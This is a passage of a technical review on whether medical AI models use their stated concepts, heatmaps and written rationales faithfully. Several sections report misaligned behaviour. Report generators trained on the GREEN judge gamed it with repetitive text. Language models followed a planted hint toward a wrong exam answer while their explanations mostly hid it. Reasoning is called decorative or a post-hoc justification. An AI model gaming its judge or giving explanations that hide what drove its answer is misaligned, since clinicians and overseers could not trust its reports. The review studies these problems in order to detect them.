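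Correcting a model's finding can make its diagnosis wrong. Suppose a model predicts spiculation wrongly for 10 of 100 nodules, and one latent feature records whether the right diagnosis matches the predicted spiculation value. If they match, the diagnosis head outputs "malignant" for "spiculated" and "benign" for "smooth". If they don't, it does the reverse. All 100 diagnoses are therefore right. If a doctor then corrects the ten spiculation errors, the latent feature stays the same, and those ten diagnoses become wrong.

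Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the paper, had earlier proposed sufficiency and localisation as the conditions for benign leakage. Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can meet the localisation condition exactly and come as close as one likes to meeting the sufficiency condition, yet correcting its concepts can still increase the squared error by any amount. The proof does not show that such models are common.

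Their experiments suggest that correcting concepts often does some harm, but that the harm is usually small. They trained hybrid models on bird photographs, using 80 lists of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. One group of models had Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term, which penalises errors after full correction. In these models, correcting all the concepts slightly reduced the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections.

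This percentage counts any increase in the average loss, however small. The largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054, compared with 0.0198 from correcting everything in models without the extra term. Harm was greater when the concept list omitted more of what the task needed, as medical lists often do.

Verghese and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty for each step that makes the prediction worse:

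L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

With this term, the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average largest increase fell to 0.0004. Species accuracy hardly changed, going from 78.2% to 78.1%. The corrections came in random order, whereas a doctor would choose which findings to check, so the rates in a clinic could be quite different.

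If a correct finding makes the diagnosis worse, the diagnosis depends on that finding's value, but the model uses the value differently from the way a clinician would. In DS-HCBN, correct findings did no harm because they had almost no influence on the diagnosis, which is the opposite result for judging faithfulness.

### Models trained to respond to corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga describes a model's response to interventions on its concepts as a practical test of whether the model uses them correctly. The test should distinguish a model that bases its prediction on its concepts from one that only outputs them alongside the prediction. But developers can train a model to respond well to interventions, by replacing some predicted concepts with the true ones during training or by penalising prediction errors made after concepts are corrected.

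The test remains valid in an ordinary hybrid model despite this training, because the diagnosis head performs the same calculation before and after a correction. If correcting a concept value changes the output, the output depends on that value. However, the improvement from correct findings does not show how much of the uncorrected diagnosis came from the latent features.

In some other designs, a correction changes how the model calculates its prediction. The energy-based robot classifier that Skirzyński and colleagues tested does not use its concept values until someone corrects one. It may then respond well to the correction, even though the concepts it displayed played no part in its original prediction.

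Concept embedding models raise a subtler problem. For each concept, such a model computes one vector for "present", v⁺, and one for "absent", v⁻, both from the image. It passes a blend of the two to the diagnosis head:

v = ĉ v⁺ + (1 − ĉ) v⁻

If a doctor sets spiculation to "present", then ĉ becomes 1 and the head receives only v⁺. During training with corrections, the head most often receives the vector that matches the true answer. The model can therefore learn to put extra information about the diagnosis into the matching vector and leave it out of the other. For a spiculated nodule, v⁺ might encode "this is cancer" for reasons unrelated to spiculation. Correcting the finding would then improve the diagnosis by selecting the more informative vector.

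Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They tested for it by comparing how much task information the matching and non-matching vectors contain. They found it in models trained on a synthetic table and on bird photographs, but not in those trained on two sets of synthetic images or on skin lesions. It was stronger when training included more corrections. Substituting wrong findings would not reveal this leakage. The head would receive the less informative vectors, so accuracy would fall just as it would in a model that really used the findings.

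## Testing whether a finding is read from the right part of the image

An intervention starts from a concept value that the model has already computed. It can show that a spiculation score of 4 affected the diagnosis, but the network may have derived that score from the nodule's size or from something else that made the scan look like cancer. To find out, researchers have to trace the score back to the image or change the image itself.

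### Correct findings from the wrong evidence

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, so X-rays that show a pneumothorax often show a drain too. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) studies this problem with training and validation sets in which 75% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax contain a drain and 75% of those without one do not. A model that detected only drains would be right about the pneumothorax 75% of the time on held-out X-rays with the same proportions. The paper's test sets contain all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax in equal numbers, so the same model would be right only half the time.

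Ordinary held-out cases cannot reveal the problem because they contain the same correlation as the training cases, so any cue that worked in training also works on them.

Other findings can serve as cues too. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, an extended version of a 2023 workshop paper, give a bound on how well this can work. Suppose there are s cues, each of them a particular value of some other concept. Each cue occurs in at least a share β of the images, and when it occurs, it gives the wrong answer about the target concept at most a share α of the time. Some predictor that uses only these cues then has an error of at most:

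error ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

If five cues each apply to half of the images and are right 90% of the time, the error is at most 0.10 + 0.03, or 13%. The 0.03 is the chance that no cue applies, and it is this small only if the cues occur independently.

A network can also predict findings from the diagnosis. Saralajew and colleagues point out that because CUB labels concepts by species, a network that recognised the species could score 100% on the concepts without examining any wings or beaks.

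### Heatmaps for birds and playing cards

In 2021, researchers began checking where concept predictions come from. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used saliency maps, which are heatmaps of how much each pixel contributed to an output. Their main method, integrated gradients, gradually fades the image in from a baseline b (here, random noise) and adds up how strongly the concept value responds to each pixel along the way:

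contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂ĉ/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

The test used photographs for which the bottleneck had predicted the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods. This happened with both joint and independent training, so it was not just a result of training the concepts and the species together.

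The evidence was a few example pictures, with no count of how often the maps missed. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspected that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to bottlenecks. Their knee X-ray experiment included numbers, but it concerned leakage. Jointly trained models with only one of the ten findings had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50 in the arthritis grade, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 when the grade was predicted from the true value of that finding.

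Later studies found similar patterns in images of birds. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that the bird's eye was important for many unrelated concepts. A heatmap centred on the eye looks right for "eye colour", and a user who saw only that map would not know that the network used the same pixels for other concepts. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) replaced example pictures with a score for how often a concept's heatmap falls on the body part people had annotated. According to Saralajew and colleagues, most concepts failed this test with all eight image networks tried.

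Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the labels were the cause and tested this with pictures of three playing cards. Each concept was a specific card, such as the four of clubs, and the task was to name the poker hand. They drew the cards at random in one version and used only six fixed hands in another, so that the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together.

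For most concepts, 70–80% of the positive relevance fell on the right card when the cards were random, but the share was low when the hands were fixed, because a network can then predict the three and four from the two of hearts. Concept accuracy was 99.99% with fixed hands and 99.93% with random ones, so it did not show that the networks had used the wrong cards.

Furby and colleagues also trained bottlenecks on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, and compared the heatmaps with regions that two radiologists had outlined. When each X-ray had its own labels, the heatmaps differed between findings, and most of the examples they show were roughly in the right place. When they kept only X-rays with one fixed combination of findings, the heatmaps for all the findings looked alike. Even with individual labels, for every finding, an average of about 40% or less of the positive relevance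 fell inside the radiologists' outlines. These results suggest that varied, accurate labels help a network use the right evidence but do not guarantee that it will.

### Changing the image outside the finding

A more direct test is to alter the image and recompute the concept value. If the network reads tail colour from the tail, hiding the tail should change the value and hiding the head should not. Raman and colleagues call this property locality and tested it in several ways.

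Their harshest test leaves a concept's own region untouched and searches for whatever changes elsewhere move its value most:

locality leakage = (1/k) Σⱼ max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

Here g(x)ⱼ is the predicted value of concept j, k is the number of concepts, and x′ is any image identical to x inside that concept's region. The test images were simple pictures with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, and the shapes were independent of one another. All the networks identified every shape correctly, but the search still found changes outside a concept's region that shifted its predicted value by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

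This is weak evidence about ordinary images, because the search can produce pixel patterns that no camera would. A milder test compares real images in which the concept is the same but other things differ. On pictures with eight shapes, the value varied by only 0.06 once the training set included half of the possible combinations of shapes. More varied training data also reduced this variation on photographs.

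Raman and colleagues used masking to test whether a model reads a concept from the right part of the image. They blacked out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept, and measured how much the concept value changed on average.

| Images | Model | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
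| Birds | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On birds, hiding the named part had almost the same effect as hiding a different one. Raman and colleagues conclude that the networks infer a tail's colour from the head and body. They recommend concept embedding models as a partial remedy because these had lower locality leakage on the shapes (0.72 instead of 1.00). But the masking results on the shapes favour the standard bottleneck, which responded almost ten times as strongly to masking the right region as to masking the wrong one. The embedding model responded almost equally to both.

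Saralajew and colleagues tested this again in 2026 with their 33-pixel patch model, which let them trace every concept value to an exact place in the image. When they trained it on species-level labels, the strongest patch was near the head for 80% of head concepts, but near the body for only 18% of body concepts. A model trained this way can predict body concepts from the head, because the head identifies the species well and the species determines all the labels. When they used labels for each photograph instead, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but only 8% for tail concepts and 4% for leg concepts.

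They also blurred the part each concept refers to. In a concept embedding model, this lowered the concept value by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of the cases tested, so the model's predictions depended on the blurred part even though the displayed concept barely changed. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses a similar test that deletes the concept's region. Saralajew and colleagues report that bottlenecks trained without human concept labels kept 87–90% of their concept values in that test.

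### An audit of heatmaps for chest X-rays

The most thorough medical test of this kind is *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which examined vision-language models that answer questions such as whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart. Developers often present a heatmap of such a model's attention, the weight it gives to each patch of the image, as the explanation for its answer. The study compared these heatmaps with radiologists' annotations and with the effect of hiding parts of the image. It tested LLaVA-RAD, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, and three versions of MedGemma, two of which had extra training to give consistent answers when a question is reworded. Two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays served as positive controls.

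The first comparison used 637 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around findings. A broad heatmap will overlap almost any box, so Sadanandan and Behzadan also scored, for comparison, boxes that they had shifted, moved far away or resized at random. For the base version of MedGemma, coverage was lowest for the true boxes, at 0.037, compared with 0.042 for shifted boxes, 0.048 for randomly sized ones and 0.052 for distant ones.

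They next used 643 X-rays with exact outlines of the findings. For each heatmap, they measured whether its peak fell inside the outline, what share of its weight fell inside, and how well it ranked pixels inside the outline above pixels outside. No heatmap method put more than 22% of the weight inside the outline for any of the vision-language models.

The third comparison tested cause and effect. For the MedGemma models, they divided each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid, covered each of the 256 patches in turn with plain grey, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell:

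effect of patch = margin with the full image − margin with the patch hidden

This gives a map of the regions that affected the answer. If attention explains the answer, it should be high where the effect is large, so the attention map and the effect map should have a positive rank correlation.

| Model | Correlation of attention with effect | Share of effect inside radiologists' box | Share of attention inside box |
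|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, some layers retrained | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

Only LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect for its attention to match. Every vision-language model in the heatmap audit failed at least one of the three comparisons.

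The table also shows that a model's answers can depend on the annotated regions more than its heatmaps suggest. For MedGemma, the radiologists' boxes contained a larger share of the effect than of the attention. Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern. Its attention fell inside the boxes more than any other model's did, but hardly any of the effect came from there.

Whether a model uses the right region can vary between collections. CheXagent, a vision-language model specialised in chest X-rays, does not provide attention maps, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid either the radiologists' box or a random area of the same size. The difference in effect between the two was 0.038 on one collection, which was not distinguishable from zero, and 0.568 on another. On that second collection, the correlation between attention and effect for MedGemma was slightly positive, at about 0.06, so the sign of the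 correlation is not stable, though attention was still a poor guide to the effect.

The classifiers are meant to show that a model with better evidence would pass. The paper reports that they passed all three comparisons, but it gives their figures only for the exact outlines and, for one classifier, for a further test that restores the image in order of importance. Their advantage is also smaller than the summary suggests. The DenseNet classifier's heatmap peaked inside the outline 37.5% of the time, 12.5 percentage points above a shuffled control. A version of MedGemma, with a heatmap method that combines attention and gradients, reached 39.7%, 17.1 points above its control. The audit's strongest result, that attention did not match the effect of hiding patches, does not depend on the classifiers.

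### What a heatmap can establish

A heatmap test is better at refuting than supporting the claim that a network derived a concept value from the right evidence. If the value for "leg colour" stays the same when the leg is hidden, the network did not need the leg. But some heatmaps do not show which regions their model used, so a heatmap that misses the finding is good evidence against the claim only if hiding the highlighted region changes the output. For example, the heatmaps for the hybrid lung nodule model DS-HCBN did no better than a random ordering of regions.

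A heatmap that lands on the nodule is even weaker evidence. Parveen and Zia showed this with their strict bottleneck for lung nodules, which learns to ignore parts of the image and can show which parts it used for each concept. During training, it received outlines of the nodule for half of the patients. They retrained it with the concept and malignancy labels shuffled between nodules but the outlines intact. The retrained network predicted the concepts no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.501. Yet the correlation between its concept maps and the original network's was 0.753, about the same as the 0.750 between two networks trained on the real labels. A map can therefore cover the nodule even when the network has not learned to recognize concepts such as spiculation.

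Cropping can also make a heatmap look better than it is. Developers usually centre the scan on the nodule, so a fixed blob in the middle scores well. In Parveen and Zia's study, the share falling inside the nodule was 33% for such a blob and 20% for the network's heatmaps. When they shifted the crops so that the nodule was off-centre, the blob's share fell to 3% and the network's was 22%. This showed that the network had located the nodule, which could not be established from the centred crops.

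Even a perfectly accurate heatmap shows only where in the image the evidence was. A network that predicts spiculation from the spikes and one that predicts it from the nodule's size could both produce a heatmap covering the nodule.

### Images that differ in one finding

To test whether a spiculation score depends on a nodule's spikes or its size, researchers need counterfactual images, which are copies of the scan with only one finding changed. If removing the spikes lowers the score and shrinking the nodule does not, the score depends on the spikes.

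Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a bottleneck that produces such images itself. Its latent features come from an image generator, so the model can turn altered features back into a picture:

1. An encoder converts the image into the generator's latent features, and the concept heads predict the findings from these.
2. To examine one finding, the method moves the features by a series of steps in the direction that raises or lowers its score.
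3. The generator draws a new image after each step.
4. The method subtracts the unaltered reconstruction from each new image, keeps the pixels that changed most, and marks those that appear in at least five of the comparisons.

A series of steps helps because a large change tends to alter correlated features too, while a small one may be invisible. When predicting concepts, the model had the same average F1 score as the best alternatives, 63% on skin lesions and 39% on chest X-rays. The F1 score balances missed findings against false alarms.

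Fang and colleagues conclude that their maps are more precise than those of the other models, but they support this only with example pictures. They had annotated regions for the skin lesions and could have calculated how much the maps overlapped with them. The change in the concept score is not a test in itself either, because the method moves the features in exactly the direction that changes the score. The generated picture is informative. If raising "spiculation" also makes the nodule larger, the score probably depends partly on size, although the generator may have learned the same correlation and enlarged the nodule itself.

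An editing tool separate from the model under test avoids this built-in agreement. *RoentMod* (2025) describes one that adds a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray while largely preserving the rest. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) instead changes the X-ray view, which should not affect whether a classifier detects fluid around the lungs. It trains a classifier for this fluid on collections with ten different degrees of linkage between fluid and view, then redraws each test image in another view. As a control, it also flips the images and makes other small changes that preserve the view. The paper reports that comparing the original and edited images reveals when the classifier relies on the view, which accuracy measures miss. The result still depends on the editor, because an edit that accidentally removes some of the fluid would make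 a sound classifier look faulty.

### Training with radiologists' regions

Developers can also train a model to use the right region. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Causal Alignment for Reliable Disease Diagnosis*, do this with counterfactual images. For each training image x, their method searches for a small change that would reverse the diagnosis, giving x*. It then penalises any part of that change outside the region that radiologists marked:

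L_align = (1/n) Σ ‖(x*ᵢ − xᵢ) ⊙ (1 − mᵢ)‖₁

The mask mᵢ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere, so the product ⊙ keeps only the changes outside it. A model that relied on a label in the corner of the scan would receive a large penalty, because changing the label would reverse its diagnosis.

A fuller version first predicts the findings, then predicts the diagnosis from them. It also penalises the diagnosis head for depending on any finding that the method does not identify as a cause of the radiologist's malignancy rating. To identify these causes, Liu and colleagues assume that radiologists judge malignancy only from the listed findings and that nothing else influences both the findings and the malignancy rating. That is doubtful in LIDC-IDRI, where the same radiologists rated both.

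To test the method, they added a false clue to the images. In the training images, every malignant case had a plus sign in the corner and every benign case had a minus sign, but in the test images the signs were random. In the table, heatmap precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the region the radiologists marked.

| Training | Lung nodules: heatmap precision | Lung nodules: accuracy | Breast masses: heatmap precision | Breast masses: accuracy |
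|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.057 | 53.5% | 0.143 | 59.2% |
| Image regions aligned | 0.587 | 70.1% | 0.621 | 63.3% |
| Regions and findings aligned | 0.751 | 72.2% | 0.805 | 65.6% |
| Only the marked region as input | 1.000 | 78.9% | 1.000 | 72.6% |

Alignment stopped the models from relying on the planted sign, but the gain in accuracy is harder to judge. Of the five earlier methods that Liu and colleagues tested on lung nodules, one scored 65.6% and another 34.3%, with almost no variation between training runs. Those figures add up to nearly 100%, as they would if one model called every nodule benign and the other called every nodule malignant. If so, the best aligned model beat a constant answer by about seven percentage points. Cropping the image to the marked region worked better than alignment, but someone has to mark the region for every new patient.

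For lung nodules, the marked region is a box around the whole nodule. The penalty therefore discourages a network from using the corner of the scan, but not from inferring spiculation from the nodule's size. Preventing that would require annotations of the spikes, or training images in which the spikes vary but the nodule's size does not.

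## Written explanations trained as an auxiliary task

Some clinical models explain a decision with a sentence or a chain of reasoning instead of a list of scores. Developers often train these models on explanations written by a person or another model, then measure how closely the model's own explanations match reference explanations on held-out cases. This is another form of concept agreement. A model could write "the spiculated margin suggests cancer", match the radiologist's sentence word for word, and still have based its diagnosis on the nodule's size.

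### Scoring the text

There are four common ways to score a written explanation against a reference:

- Word overlap. BLEU combines the shares of the text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference.
- Embedding similarity. BERTScore uses a language model to turn the words into lists of numbers and compares those, so that synonyms can match.
- Matching of findings. RadGraph F1, as *RadSEM* (2026) describes it, extracts the findings and the relations between them from both texts and compares the two sets.
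- Ratings. A clinician or a language model grades the text. GREEN, for example, uses a language model to identify clinically significant errors.

Suppose the reference explanation is "The nodule has a spiculated margin, which suggests cancer." Replacing "spiculated" with "smooth" makes the explanation wrong, but eight of its nine words still match. The explanation "Spikes radiate from the lesion's edge, so malignancy is likely" is right, but only one of its ten words matches the reference.

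*RadEval* (2025) compares several scores with the number of significant errors that radiologists counted in generated reports. Across all reports, higher GREEN scores were associated with fewer errors, while BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 were not significantly related to the number of errors. BLEU and BERTScore did better at ranking several reports on the same study.

*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that language-model judges whose scores correlate with experts' can still miscount errors, especially when a report omits several findings. A model can also learn to exploit the judge it is trained with. According to *RadMatch* (2026), using the judge GREEN as a training reward produced reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition. *CRIMSON* (2026) introduces a judge that ranked reports as radiologists would in all 30 test cases,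 while earlier measures did so in fewer than 35%, though the same team designed the cases and the judge.

Even a perfect judge of a model's written reasoning could not tell from it how the model reached its decision. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten commercial models on 300 hospital cases and used the rated quality of their reasoning "as a proxy for interpretability". Three language models graded both the diagnoses and the reasoning, and the two grades correlated at 0.85. This correlation does not rule out superficial pattern matching, although the paper concludes that it does. A model that matched patterns and then wrote a textbook justification would also get two high grades when its diagnosis was right and two low ones when it was wrong.

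### Reason2Decide

In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) trained language models to make a decision and write a rationale for it. Their main dataset comes from a telephone health line in Alberta, Canada. The model reads a nurse's note and chooses one of 12 recommendations, from home care to going to the emergency department now.

Training has two stages. The model first learns only to write the reference rationale from the note. It then learns both tasks together by reducing this loss:

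L = α L_decision + (1 − α) L_rationale

The weight α rises from 0 to 0.7 early in the second stage and stays there. When the model is trained to write rationales, its prompt also contains a decision. At first this is always the correct decision, but later it is the model's own prediction up to 90% of the time. Without this change, the model would learn to explain only correct decisions, but in use it must also explain its mistakes.

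When in use, the model first predicts the decision from the note, then writes a rationale from the note and that decision. Because the decision comes first, editing the rationale cannot change it. Most of the reference rationales were also after-the-fact explanations, since in the experiments on the full dataset, a language model wrote them from the note and the correct decision.

The largest version had a macro F1 (the average F1 score over the 12 recommendations) of 60.6 and a BLEU score of 24.1, compared with 59.4 and 23.6 for the best earlier method of training on rationales. The results for the medium-sized version with parts of the training removed are more informative about what the text scores measure.

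| Training | Macro F1 | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 59.92 | 22.74 | 92.09 |
| Second stage only | 58.25 | 19.95 | 91.65 |
| First stage only | 0.00 | 20.72 | 91.78 |
| Decisions only, no rationales | 57.10 | – | – |

The model trained only in the first stage never learned to output a decision, yet its rationales scored nearly as well as those of the full model. These scores are therefore almost no evidence of how the full model reached its decisions. Training on rationales did seem to improve the decisions, much as training on concepts improved Koh and colleagues' parallel-head bird classifier.

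The scores also depend on who wrote the references. With a small model and 12% of the data, BLEU was 16.5 against references from a language model and 26.6 against the nurses' references, which follow a fixed style. BERTScore was instead higher against the language model's references (91.0) than against the nurses' (88.1).

Hasan and colleagues also had a language model grade whether each rationale justified the predicted decision. The largest version of their model scored 4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.19 for the best earlier method. This grading is a useful check for contradictions, but a model that receives the decision before it writes the rationale should score well. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that no person assessed the rationales, and they did not test whether the decision and the rationale relied on the same parts of the note.

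A model can diagnose poorly even when its answers agree with its explanations. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four models for a BI-RADS category and a one-sentence explanation. On one large collection, the answer and the category implied by the explanation were both wrong in 56% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. Two models described the breast as normal in a mammogram whose correct category was 0, which means the patient needs more imaging. One answered 0, which contradicted its explanation but counted as correct. The other answered 1, the category for a normal mammogram, and was counted as wrong.

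### WeNLEX

Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, tried to train for faithfulness directly. Their system explains a chest X-ray classifier that predicts diagnoses, such as pneumonia, and evidence for them, such as a lung opacity. They argue that training on one human explanation per image teaches a model to reproduce the annotators' reasoning rather than the classifier's. WeNLEX instead needs only five clinicians' explanations per diagnosis, and its training combines three losses:

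- The plausibility loss makes the generated explanations for a diagnosis resemble the clinicians' explanations as a group, without pairing them to particular images.
- The reconstruction loss tests whether the explanations contain enough information to recreate what the classifier detected. A generator draws an X-ray from each explanation, and the classifier's features for these drawings should match its features for the original.
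- The classification loss requires the classifier to make the same prediction from the drawing as it did from the original.

With m explanations for an image x, the reconstruction loss is the distance

L_recons = ‖h(x) − (1/m) Σⱼ h(G(eⱼ))‖

Here h gives the classifier's features, G is the generator and eⱼ is the embedding of explanation j, a list of 768 numbers. The generator receives these numbers rather than the words a user will read, so the embedding could contain information that is lost when a decoder turns it into a sentence. This is the same problem as leakage from a soft concept value.

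Rio-Torto and colleagues assessed the text quality of the finished sentences by measuring their similarity to the clinicians' explanations, using only cases in which the classifier got both the diagnosis and the evidence right. To assess faithfulness, they checked whether each sentence named the evidence that the classifier had predicted. They also used another model, CheXagent, to find the area of the X-ray that the sentence described, then hid that area and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed.

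| Version | Similarity to clinicians' text | Names predicted evidence (F1) | Predictions changed by hiding the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, one human explanation per case | 48.0 | 10.4 | 97.6% |
| Plausibility loss, adversarial training | 36.2 | 4.9 | 94.7% |
| Plausibility loss, direct matching | 50.4 | 7.6 | 92.0% |
| Direct matching + reconstruction | 47.5 | 9.3 | 92.5% |
| All three losses | 47.4 | 9.4 | 91.5% |
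| All three, classifier trained jointly | 45.4 | 10.6 | 95.7% |

The similarity and evidence scores both improved when Rio-Torto and colleagues replaced adversarial training, in which a second network tries to tell the two groups of explanations apart, with direct matching of the groups. Adding the reconstruction loss raised the evidence score by 1.7 points but lowered similarity by 2.9. The researchers interpret this as a gain in faithfulness with a small loss of similarity, but the support for that is weak. When they trained the version with all three losses three times, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for the evidence score and 3.4 for similarity.

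The evidence score is out of 100, so even the best version did badly. This may be partly because the score gives rare kinds of evidence as much weight as lung opacity, which appears in about 77% of the clinicians' explanations.

The earlier model, which Rio-Torto and colleagues consider unfaithful by design, does better on the test that hides part of the image. It has a different classifier, so the scores are not directly comparable. The test also barely distinguishes between versions. Adversarial training produced very repetitive explanations for each diagnosis, yet hiding the areas they described still changed 94.7% of predictions. Hiding any area of that size might change as many. Sadanandan and Behzadan hid random areas for comparison in their audit of chest X-ray models, but Rio-Torto and colleagues did not.

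### Why text is harder to intervene on

A numeric concept occupies a fixed place in the model, so an experimenter can change spiculation from 4 to 1 and keep every other value the same. A written rationale has no fixed list of variables, so after deleting "spiculated", the experimenter may find that a later sentence still mentions an irregular border. Rewriting the text also changes its length and style, so the experiment needs a control that paraphrases the text without changing any facts.

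What an intervention can show depends on when the model writes the text. With r for the written explanation, there are two common arrangements:

- Answer first: ŷ = f(x), then r = g(x, ŷ). Reason2Decide and WeNLEX work this way. As with parallel heads, there is no path from the explanation to the answer.
- Reasoning first: r = g(x), then ŷ = f(x, r). This is chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out steps before its answer. The text can affect the answer, but the model still has the question and the image, much as a hybrid model still has its latent features.

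Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, its internal state may already determine the answer, and the written reasoning is then a fluent justification of that answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) concludes that checklists verify what an explanation states but not why the model states it, so measuring faithfulness requires an intervention.

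### Planting a hint in the question

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". The models chose that option on 74% to 85% of the questions, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

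These explanations left out something that had changed the answer, so they were at least incomplete. But the omission does not show that the written reasoning had no effect, because the hint may have changed the answer by changing the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that this happened in several experiments on general questions, even when the reasoning did not mention the hint.

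Afolabi and colleagues also had the models quote the part of the question that supported each step. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This method tests the cited evidence rather than the reasoning text. A question may also contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a sound answer can stay the same when one is removed.

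They report that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, but this compares the share of wrong answers that removals corrected with the share of right answers that they spoiled. Each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers and 86 to 92 right ones, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

### Damaging the reasoning

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested 14 language models on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. Eleven were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

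They first changed a clinical detail in the question, such as the patient's age or whether a condition was acute or chronic. In 72.9% of cases, the open models' new reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. When they changed acute mountain sickness to chronic, for example, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that keeping the original answer was defensible for 98.5% of them. The result therefore depends on the reasoning failing to reflect the change. The figure was similar, at 74.3%, when a language model judged the reasoning by its meaning instead of by particular words. This check could catch cases where a model took a detail into account without repeating it.

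Xu and colleagues then damaged the reasoning by cutting it short, deleting or reordering steps, replacing a decisive word or inserting filler, and had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero. GPT-4o scored 85% whether its reasoning was intact or damaged, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82% in both cases. At the median, nine of the open models also did about as well without writing any reasoning.

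These results suggest that the models did not need the written reasoning to answer such questions. However, accuracy can stay the same when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The models also still had the full question, so they could work out the answer again.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They would call it "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribed what drove the answer. Training for reasoning gave no consistent improvement. The rate at which the reasoning did not register an edit and the answer stayed the same was 80% for HuatuoGPT-o1, which its developers had trained for medical reasoning, and 51% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The second rate was lower mostly because the model's answers changed more often without the reasoning registering the edit.

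### Rewriting the reasoning to imply another answer

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, reached a more favourable result with two models that answer questions about medical images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. They had GPT-4o-mini change one clinical detail in the model's own reasoning so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer. They gave the edited text back to the model either as "evidence" in the prompt or as if the model had just written it. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that the edited text implied.

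| Model | As evidence in the prompt | As the model's own preceding text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% |

Paraphrasing the text without changing any clinical detail altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content. The way the text was presented also affected the answers, especially for LLaVA-Med. When Bhowal and colleagues put the edited text in the prompt and labelled it "your own earlier finding", LLaVA-Med gave the answer the text implied only 16.0% of the time.

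This does not contradict the study by Xu and colleagues, who mostly damaged the reasoning without making it support a particular wrong answer. Bhowal and colleagues made the reasoning contradict the original answer. A model may be able to answer without its written reasoning but still follow that reasoning when it contradicts the model's original answer. The test by Bhowal and colleagues shows that written reasoning can change an answer, but not that it produced the original one.

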